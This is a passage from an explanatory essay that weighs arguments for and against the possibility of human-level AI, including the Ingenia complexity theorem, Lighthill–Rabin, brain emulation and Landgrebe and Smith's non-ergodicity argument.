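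Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that for some power $d$ they stay above $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, suppose that $n=100$ and only one of two possible behaviours is human. With $\epsilon=\delta=1/n$, the program has to be right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and the method may fail to find such a program 99 times out of 100. Ingenia also knows that a good enough program of the permitted length exists.

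The Ingenia theorem states that this problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is intractable. The difficulty lies in finding the program, so the problem would be intractable even if the program itself ran quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only seems human-like.

They extend this conclusion to abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also deals with an unlimited range of situations. They add that building a mind in parts wouldn't help. If engineers could quickly build every part and quickly combine them, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

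### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example consists of a string $x$ of $n$ bits and a single bit $y$. We receive examples, a number $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$.
2. No program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, is right with a probability above $\tfrac12+2^{-n^{1-\gamma}}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

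The task is to work out which case holds. In the second case, the extra term is tiny ($2^{-100}$ when $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $n=10{,}000$), so no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip.

A perfectly predictable source can be hard to tell from one that can't be predicted better than chance. Suppose a short program computes $y$ from $x$ using a secret key, as in a cipher. To anyone without the key, the values of $y$ can look like coin tosses, although a program containing the key would predict every one. According to van Rooij and colleagues, a result about learning programs that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

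Now suppose that some method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give $M$ the examples, with $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour, and set $K=k$.
2. Run $M$ many times, and test each program it produces on new examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

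With $n=100$ and $\epsilon=\delta=1/100$ again, if a perfect program exists, each run has at least a 1% chance of finding one that is right 51% of the time. The probability that a thousand runs all fail is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Testing a program on a million new examples typically measures its success rate to within about 0.05 percentage points, which is enough to tell 51% from 50%. If no perfect program exists, no program that $M$ produces can do noticeably better than chance, because $M$'s programs have at most $k$ bits. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer, and it runs in polynomial time if $M$ does.

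So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give us a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. This is a contradiction only if no such algorithm exists, which nobody has proved. Complexity theorists write the assumption as $\mathrm{NP}\not\subseteq\mathrm{BPP}$, where BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Proving it would also prove that P and NP are different. Most experts believe the assumption, and it would be odd to reject the theorem for this reason alone. But the theorem is conditional, unlike Turing's theorem about halting.

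### Human behaviour or any behaviour

The best-developed criticism is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work for the formal problem but argues that this problem isn't about people. The original paper introduces Ingenia with $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof $\mathcal{D}$ can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently.

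The difference matters in the first step of the reduction, where $M$ receives examples that have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on these, and then it couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every distribution of this kind. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

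To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so we can replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" without changing the mathematics. It would then follow that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, when it is trivial.

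The Ingenia theorem thus needs the premise that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues don't prove this. Guerzhoy compares their inference to calling one logic puzzle intractable because the general problem is NP-hard. A host who reasoned this way would give up on planning a party whose conditions each mention only two people, even though that case is easy to solve.

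Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result underestimates the real difficulty, because real engineers have messy data from the internet while Ingenia's data are perfect. They are right about the data, but Guerzhoy points out that the proof also makes Ingenia's task harder than the real one, since her method has to cope with every distribution. Because her task is easier in one way and harder in another, the proof doesn't set a lower limit on the real difficulty.

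Another possible defence is that $\mathcal{D}$ isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. But it excludes very little. A computer can efficiently produce endless strings that no person would write, and human chess moves must follow the rules of chess, which most distributions don't.

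In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion more strongly, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The theorem can't support this comparison, because it describes how the worst cases grow as situations get longer and doesn't give a number of years for any particular task.

To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and then prove that it is hard to learn. They could try using the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. Suppose a spy encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a random key that the spy uses once and then destroys. If the data contain the encrypted messages but not the keys, no learner can predict the encrypted messages.

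Guerzhoy doesn't think this is an interesting learning problem, since leaving out the necessary data can make anything unlearnable. Another person couldn't predict the messages either, so a machine that fails to predict them is no less human-like. If the data include the intermediate steps of a calculation, or computer code for the algorithm, learning may become much easier. People also may not be able to carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, given how little they can hold in memory.

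A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into learning methods. The no free lunch theorem shows that no learner does well on all problems, but a learner can suit one kind of problem. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which works well for photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that the right built-in assumptions for human behaviour don't exist, not that anyone has found them. Nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, either.

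### Whether existing programs beat chance

Van Rooij and colleagues set a low standard to make their theorem stronger, but the low standard also makes the theorem easier to compare with experience. If the theorem were true of real human behaviour, no feasible method could produce a program that predicts people noticeably better than chance.

Some human behaviour is easy to predict. When you greet people, they usually greet you back. Suppose that greetings make up 1% of all situations and that there are always two possible behaviours, one of them human. A program that gets greetings right 90% of the time, and guesses in every other situation, is right

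$$0.01\times90\%+0.99\times50\%=50.4\%$$

of the time. It has almost no understanding of people, but it does better than chance.

Language models do much better than chance on written text. Suppose the situation is a text that breaks off in the middle, and the behaviour is the next character, which is one of 26 letters or a space. If five of these 27 characters could sensibly come next, a random choice is sensible about 19% of the time. A chatbot that writes readable English makes a sensible choice nearly every time.

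This doesn't strictly refute the theorem, because "non-negligible" describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, while any real test uses situations of limited length. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that a particular existing model falls short.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard. They write that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But a very good program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are about $10^{301}$ possible situations, so a program that is right in 99% of them is still wrong in about $10^{299}$.

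Their evidence is that AI systems seem human-like in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. They cite studies of how neural networks recognise speech and how language models handle less common features of language. These studies are evidence that the systems tested weren't very human-like. However, the theorem is only about beating chance, and a system can do that while falling far short of human-likeness. A human-level machine might also fail such tests, because it doesn't have to make the same mistakes as people.

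They also say that if you think your AI is very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". Harder tests are a good idea. But if we treat every success as a sign that the test was too easy, no result could count against applying the theorem to real systems.

### An older argument about mathematical proofs

Since the 1970s, people have used complexity theory to argue that AI has narrow limits. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill blamed the disappointing results of early AI on a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows far faster than computers improve. A year later the computer scientist Michael Rabin made the argument more precise for programs that prove theorems.

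Rabin's main example was Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this system is true, so the problem is decidable. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm, for every sufficiently large length $n$, needs more than

$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps for some statement of that length. When $cn$ reaches 10, this is $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Rabin concluded that even in elementary parts of mathematics, deciding rather short statements would often be impossible in practice.

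Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, give an updated version of the Lighthill–Rabin argument:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and we can measure how difficult it is by the complexity of a general problem: given any statement, does it follow from the axioms?
2. This problem is extremely complex. It is undecidable for the axioms that mathematicians normally use, and intractable for many simpler systems.
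3. No computer that we could build and use can solve arbitrary cases of such a problem.
4. So AI will not make finding proofs substantially less difficult.

Dean and Naibo recognised that the questions mathematicians ask might be easier than the general problem. They wrote that it would be "highly germane" if automated methods had settled a famous open question, but they knew of no such case. They discussed three less famous results.

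- **The Robbins problem** asks whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1990s William McCune's theorem-proving program settled it after an eight-day run, with a proof whose key derivation had only 13 lines.
- **The Pythagorean triples problem** asks whether we can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$ all have the same colour. In 2016 a program showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.
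- **The cap set problem**, in eight dimensions, asks for the largest set of points in a grid with three positions in each direction that has no three points in a line. In work published in 2024, a language model wrote and improved short programs for building such sets. After about 2.5 million rounds it had found a set of 512 points, when the previous record was 496.

According to Dean and Naibo, all three are refined versions of brute force, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. Each question also suited this method because a single object, such as a set of points, was enough to settle it. Dean and Naibo thought that famous problems usually need new concepts or ideas from distant parts of mathematics. AI might solve one eventually, but that "may still be a long way off".

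Their second example shows how misleading the worst case can be. After some simplification, the question about the numbers up to 7,825 becomes a party problem with 3,745 guests. Inviting a guest corresponds to colouring a number red, and the host has to invite one or two of the three guests in each triple. There are about $10^{1127}$ possible guest lists. The program took about four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores, to prove that none of them works. It ruled out huge numbers of lists at once, much as the sudoku search did with grids. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all problems of this kind, but the program solved this one without it.

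### The AI proofs of 2026

Two of the famous problems that Dean and Naibo listed as open were solved within two years. The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026, with the results written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

The second was the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found a proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result about Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

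A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Two other tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, a standard library of mathematics written in Lean.

Dean and Naibo themselves say that brute force can't directly prove the Riemann hypothesis. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is equivalent to a claim about infinitely many numbers, so checking them one by one could refute it but never prove it.

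A program can in principle find a proof by searching through all possible ones, but this proof is far too long for that. Even if each of its 17 million lines had offered only two choices, the number of candidates would have more than five million digits. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge spent months working with Claude and guiding it. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Both details are much closer to how Dean and Naibo describe human solutions of famous problems than to brute-force search. The work presumably involved trying ideas and rejecting those that failed, which could be called "generate and test", but in that sense mathematicians use brute force too.

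The proof resembles the earlier computer results in its length. Dean and Naibo note that those results involved far too many steps for anyone to survey, and according to Torres, written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may need years to extract the main ideas. Claude also needed an expert's guidance, so the case doesn't show that an AI system could have produced the proof alone. Other results needed much less help. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

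These successes don't contradict any theorem in the Lighthill–Rabin argument. There is still no algorithm that decides every mathematical statement, and the 1974 result on the difficulty of Presburger arithmetic still holds. The mistake is in the first premise, which measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask by the difficulty of the general problem. Dean and Naibo saw this as a serious concern, and said they knew of no systematic attempt to measure how hard the naturally occurring questions are.

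The argument also couldn't have shown that machines would do worse than people. Dean and Naibo say that finding proofs is hard for computers and people for essentially the same reason. Mathematicians can't decide every statement either, but they have been proving difficult theorems for centuries.

The Ingenia theorem has the same weakness, because the difficulty of learning arbitrary behaviour doesn't imply that human behaviour is hard to learn. The AI proofs don't show that human behaviour is easy to learn either, because proving the Riemann hypothesis isn't typical human behaviour. A system that writes proofs in Lean can also have each attempt checked, while Dr Ingenia only has examples of what people do. An AI system might therefore become better than people at mathematics without behaving much like them.

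The proofs also don't show that worst-case results never matter in practice. Designers of ciphers look for problems that are hard in almost every case, and the best ciphers have held up against decades of attack. Learning human behaviour could be as hard as breaking a cipher, or as easy as planning a party whose conditions each mention only two people. We can't tell which from complexity theory alone, without facts about human behaviour. One relevant fact is that children learn to behave like people within a few years, though they start with a human brain.

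## Whether the brain shows that general AI is possible

A human brain is a physical object, and people can do the whole range of mental tasks that human-level AI would have to do. Some philosophers and physicists conclude that a computer could do them too. Their argument has four premises:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| People are generally intelligent. | observed, at the human-level standard |
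| People are physical systems. | well supported, though some philosophers deny it |
| A computer can simulate any physical system. | a conjecture about physics |
| A computer that simulated a person accurately enough would be generally intelligent. | true if intelligence is a matter of behaviour, and disputed otherwise |

If all four are true, some computation is generally intelligent.

Injuries and drugs can change how people think, which is evidence that people are physical systems. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Someone can deny this about the brain by holding that a non-physical mind changes what the brain does. Chalmers sees little evidence for that view, but doesn't regard the matter as "entirely settled".

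The premise about accurate simulation depends on what intelligence is. Like Block, the philosopher John Searle argues that a simulated brain could behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which is enough for human-level AI.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

The premise about simulating physical systems comes from the physicist David Deutsch. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), he started from the observation that it always takes a physical system to carry out an algorithm. A chip running a flight simulator works very differently from a person using an abacus, but both obey the same laws of physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer working with finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely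 realizable" physical system. This is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

Ordinary computers don't satisfy the principle in this strict form. In classical physics, a ball can be at any point along a line, and most points take infinitely many digits to specify. A Turing machine, however, works with separate symbols. Deutsch therefore described a new kind of universal machine, the quantum computer.

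An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum system very closely, but may need enormous computing resources to do so. A general description of 300 particles that each have two basic states takes $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, numbers, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So even if the principle is true, it doesn't follow that anyone could run the simulation.

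In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch concluded that AGI "must be possible" because, given enough time and memory, some program could reproduce whatever physical objects do in as much detail as desired. He also wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. These claims are consistent because the first is only about whether AGI could exist.

Nobody has proved Deutsch's principle, and mathematics alone can't, because it is a claim about the laws of nature. A single counterexample would refute it, and Penrose thinks the brain relies on one. But the argument about people needs a weaker assumption. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on copying brains in software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) assume only that a computer can compute the brain's activity, or that any part it can't compute makes no relevant difference to behaviour. Even this is unnecessary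 for a conversation of limited length, because a giant lookup table could supply the replies.

### Existing, being computed and being built

"AGI is possible" can mean any of three things:

- A generally intelligent physical system can exist.
- A program can be generally intelligent.
- People can build a generally intelligent machine.

People are physical systems with general intelligence, so such systems can exist. This makes it hard to argue that the laws of nature rule out every artificial one. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an exact material copy of a brain would appear to do nearly everything one could ask of an emulation. If someone assembled such a copy, it would be artificial. Anyone who thinks physics forbids this has to explain why nobody could assemble a brain even though brains grow naturally.

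The claim about programs also depends on the premise about simulation, which Penrose rejects. But Chalmers notes that on Penrose's view the brain is still a mechanical system, so people might build a machine that uses the same quantum processes. Even a proof that no program can be generally intelligent would not rule out such a machine.

To build a generally intelligent program, people would also have to find it, which they might never do even if it exists.

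A well-known theorem about neural networks leaves the same gap. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the theorem doesn't establish whether training will ever find that network. They also doubt that there is a stable function to find, because what people do depends on changing circumstances. But the function's input can include everything that has happened to a person so far, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself mean that the function has changed.

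### Copying a brain

Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue that people will one day build human-level AI:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and he allows that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent it. The claim that we will be able to emulate the brain goes well beyond Deutsch's principle. Chalmers supports it partly by pointing to progress in neuroscience and technology, so the claim is a forecast.

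In the project Sandberg and Bostrom describe, researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They would need a list of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but they wouldn't have to understand how the brain produces intelligence. In the same way, a programmer can make an old computer game run on a new machine by reproducing what the old processor did with its stored bits, without understanding how the game works.

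That programmer also doesn't have to simulate the electric currents in the old processor. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, meaning that what happens at a large scale doesn't depend on the details at a much smaller one. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting their large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. If the brain also lacks it at every level above the atom, whole brain emulation is probably infeasible.

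Most of the experts at a workshop in Oxford in 2007 thought that a suitable level exists. Their estimates ranged from a model of which neurons fire and when to one that includes the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. They thought this would take a scan with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or $1.2\times10^{24}$ cubic nanometres, so the scan would have about

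$$\frac{1.2\times10^{24}}{5\times5\times50}\approx10^{21}$$

points. At one byte per point, it would fill a billion one-terabyte drives, unless the software compressed the data as it went along. That is a huge engineering problem, but not a mathematical barrier.

Chaos is a different kind of problem, because small differences in a chaotic system grow quickly. An error of one part in a billion that doubles at every step is as large as the quantity itself after 30 steps, because $2^{30}$ is about a billion. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so an emulation would probably soon diverge from the original brain. But real brains also contain a lot of random noise, and people think sensibly despite it. If the emulation's errors were smaller than that noise, it would behave in a way the original person might have.

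Human-level AI also doesn't have to copy a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of a specific person, with that person's memories and skills, from one that has the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as people do. The second kind would be at human level even if nobody recognised its personality.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also argues that people could produce human-level intelligence without copying a brain. Evolution produced it without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

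One objection is that evolution may have needed a history too complex for people to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers mentions both possibilities but thinks the argument from evolution still has some force. Luck is hard to rule out because only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, and they would find that it had arisen among their ancestors however unlikely that was. So the argument shows that an unplanned process can produce general intelligence, but not how hard that is. It is better evidence against an absolute barrier than for success within any particular period.

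### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they agree that people are physical, but they still think AGI is impossible. They made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which came out in 2022 and in a second edition in 2025, and defended it in their October 2026 paper. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
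2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, and nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of one.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no program can reproduce human intelligence.

A system can be complicated without being complex in the book's sense. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report on a seminar about the book, gives the motion of the planets and a combustion engine as examples of "logical systems", which follow a closed set of rules. The climate, the stock market and living organisms are complex systems. According to Simon's 2023 *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the book lists seven features of complex systems. For example, their parts and boundaries change over time, they draw energy from outside, and small differences in how they start can have large effects.

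Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, such as weather forecasts, which are detailed for the next few days and only general after that. But they deny that any model can capture everything a complex system does.

### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over all possible runs. For a quantity $X(t)$ that changes over time, this means

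$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\int_0^T X(t)\,dt=E[X],$$

where $E[X]$ is the average over all possible runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll it once.

Now suppose half the coins in a bag have two heads and the other half have two tails. You draw one and toss it repeatedly. If many people do this, half of all their tosses are heads, but your own tosses are either all heads or all tails. This process is non-ergodic because each run stays forever in one of two separate regions, "always heads" or "always tails".

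Landgrebe and Smith use an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

$$\tfrac12\times1.5+\tfrac12\times0.6=1.05,$$

which looks like growth of 5% per round. But one win and one loss multiply your wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so the typical factor per round is

$$\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949,$$

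a loss of about 5%.

If many people start with £100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about £13,150. Someone who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends up with 52p. To finish ahead, a player has to win at least 56 rounds, which happens only about 14% of the time. A very small number of players with enormous winnings account for most of the average.

The coins and the gamble are both non-ergodic, yet a program of a few lines can simulate either. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack such regularity. They may be right, but non-ergodicity alone still doesn't make a process impossible to model, so their argument has to rest on some further fact about brains.

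### What a learning program loses

Ergodicity matters to Landgrebe and Smith because of how programs learn. Suppose that a program $f$ sees $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and that $\ell$ measures how wrong each of its answers is. Training makes the average error on these examples small:

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The expected error on new cases is what matters in practice. Learning theory guarantees that this error will be close to the training error only under certain conditions, including that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition, because they are non-ergodic. If so, a low training error does not guarantee a low error on future cases.

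But a non-ergodic process doesn't have to change its distribution. A program that has seen many coins from the bag can learn that each coin always lands the same way up. After one toss of a new coin, the program can predict every later toss. The new coins come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the usual guarantee applies.

People's surroundings do change, and then the guarantee is lost, but the program won't necessarily fail. Suppose a program learns addition from numbers below 1,000, and we then give it twenty-digit numbers. It will get nearly everything wrong if it memorised its examples, but everything right if it learned how to carry digits. The theory guarantees neither result, because the result depends on what the program has learned. To prove that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program can learn anything that still works well enough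 when conditions change.

They also cite evidence that flawed benchmarks exaggerate what current systems can do, but they accept that this doesn't prove their thesis.

### Their replies to the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith have three replies to the argument that a computer could simulate the brain.

One reply is that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics gives us only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or idealised settings. The principle is indeed unproved, so the simulation argument doesn't prove that AGI is possible. But the principle could still be true, and this reply gives no reason to think that the brain is an exception to it.

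Their main reply is about knowledge. In quantum mechanics, the operator

$$U(t)=e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

gives the state of an isolated system after a time $t$. Here $\hbar$ is a constant of nature, and $H$, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy. To use this formula for a brain, we would need to know $H$ and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, and also how the brain exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state.

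That is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan avoids it if the brain has scale separation, because the scan would then need to record neurons and synapses rather than every particle. Landgrebe and Smith also don't deny that the brain's workings could be computed if somebody knew them in full. If those workings can be computed, some program behaves as a person would, and they argue only that nobody can find one.

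The remaining reply is that even a perfect simulation of one brain couldn't predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. But each person's life is also a single trajectory, and people can't predict an open environment either. A simulated person who coped with the world as well as the original would have human-level intelligence.

### Whether AI needs a complete model

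Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with present mathematics. He separates two claims:

- "Epistemic Cannot": nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- "Logical Cannot": no such method can exist.

Landgrebe and Smith need the "Logical Cannot", and their book gives the halting problem as an example of the impossibility they mean. Rapaport finds no proof like Turing's in the book, only evidence for the "Epistemic Cannot". The book says the necessary revolution in mathematics is impossible and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

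Rapaport also denies that AI needs a complete model of the brain. Models are useful because they leave things out. A balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing, and would find the information distracting. People also differ, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine only has to come within the range of human ability. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

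Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for a perfect model. They say nobody knows how to model even a parrot's response to a new situation, at any level of accuracy. They attribute this to the limits of human mathematical ability, which they say can describe only regularities and probably has a biological basis. Their 2026 paper extends this argument to models that people produce by training, such as language models.

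This makes their position clearer, but a claim about the limits of human mathematical ability is a psychological claim and needs evidence. Brains also have many regularities, which is why people can learn languages, form habits and remember faces. The existence of irregular details doesn't settle whether a model of those regularities could be good enough, just as engineers can build working planes without calculating every swirl of air around a wing.

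The 2026 paper refers to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This phrase fits Rapaport's reading better than it fits the paper's claim about every possible machine.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. Rapaport replies that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, while no known law rules out AGI. Another difference is that we see generally intelligent physical systems, such as people, every day, while nobody has ever seen a perpetual-motion machine.

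### How people cope

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. This claim is a problem for their argument, because people don't have adequate mathematical models of the weather or the stock market either.

Simon presents this as a dilemma. If coping with a complex environment requires an adequate model of it, people don't cope, because their models are rough and often mistaken. If such models are enough, a machine could use them too. He adds that computer models of hurricanes, despite their flaws, are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

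Landgrebe and Smith reply that this isn't their argument. They think people cope because the brain is itself a complex system, while a machine is always a logic system. Their argument then depends on whether only a complex system can be intelligent and whether a machine can be one.

Simon doubts both. An engineer has to reproduce only human-level intelligence, which may not require a system as complex as a human being. He compares this to modelling a hurricane. We can't predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, but we can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do.

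He also argues that digital systems can have the features of complex systems. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit into a few sentences, but its patterns can develop in very complicated ways. Neural networks are another example. Their parameters keep changing during training but may never reach some regions of possible settings, which makes training non-ergodic.

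Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only imitate some of a complex system's output. But human-level AI only has to match people's performance, so imitating the right output would be enough. Their own definition of AGI covers a system that handles the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do.

The phrase "without any preparation" is also too strong. An adult who handles a new situation well draws on decades of experience and a brain shaped by evolution. Requiring a machine to manage without any equivalent would be unfair.

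### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that living things differ from algorithms in three ways:

- Organisms make and maintain themselves. A cell produces the proteins and membranes that keep it alive, so it has a goal of its own, which is to go on living. An algorithm's goals ultimately come from people.
- Organisms have no separate hardware and software. A cell's genes contain the instructions for the enzymes that read those genes, while a computer's program doesn't build the computer.
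- Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce or misleading and it often isn't clear what the problem is. An algorithm lives in a "small world" of well-defined data and rules.

Jaeger counts setting one's own goals and dealing with badly defined problems as parts of general intelligence, and concludes that algorithms can only mimic it. He also rejects the inference that a process computes because it is physical. Turing's theory describes what a person does when calculating by rote, and in Jaeger's view most physical processes don't compute anything, even though we can approximate them on a computer.

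However, the simulation argument needs only that computations can approximate physical processes, not that physical processes are computations. Jaeger accepts the approximation as trivially true. He also accepts that algorithms can simulate systems that produce themselves, though he thinks any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Rapaport's point about partial models also applies here, because an incomplete simulation may include everything that matters to the task.

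Rapaport argues that simulated intelligence can be real intelligence, even though a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, because copying something made of information can produce the real thing. For example, a program that simulates a pocket calculator really does arithmetic. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, a simulation that solves them is intelligent.

If intelligence also requires goals of one's own, Jaeger may be right that today's programs lack it. But that is a stricter standard than human-level AI, because a program's work can be just as useful when people set its goals, as a doctor's diagnosis is when someone else chose the patient.

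In his argument about large worlds, Jaeger says that no algorithm can generally work out which features of a situation are relevant, because a program would first have to define the problem, which requires knowing what is relevant. Yet he thinks that even a bacterium deals with this, using evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. These mechanisms respond to a few chemicals that mattered to the bacterium's ancestors, so they don't solve the problem of relevance in general, and a program with sensors could follow similar rules. People have far more flexible ways of deciding what matters, but Jaeger doesn't prove that no program could do as well.

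He calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework, but doesn't claim to have ruled it out altogether. He predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

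## What failed attempts and working systems can show

Sceptics point to decades of failed attempts to build AGI, while some technology executives say that it already exists. A single genuine example would prove that AGI is possible. Failed attempts can sometimes be evidence that it is impossible, but they can't prove it.

### One example against many failures

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on an asymmetry, which the earlier example of swans illustrates. One black swan refutes "all swans are white" and proves "there is a black swan", but no number of white swans can prove the first claim or refute the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. If you look in one place and don't find one, there could still be one somewhere else.

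"Some machine will be generally intelligent" is an existence claim, like "unicorns exist", and its denial, "No machine ever will be", is a universal claim, like "all swans are white".

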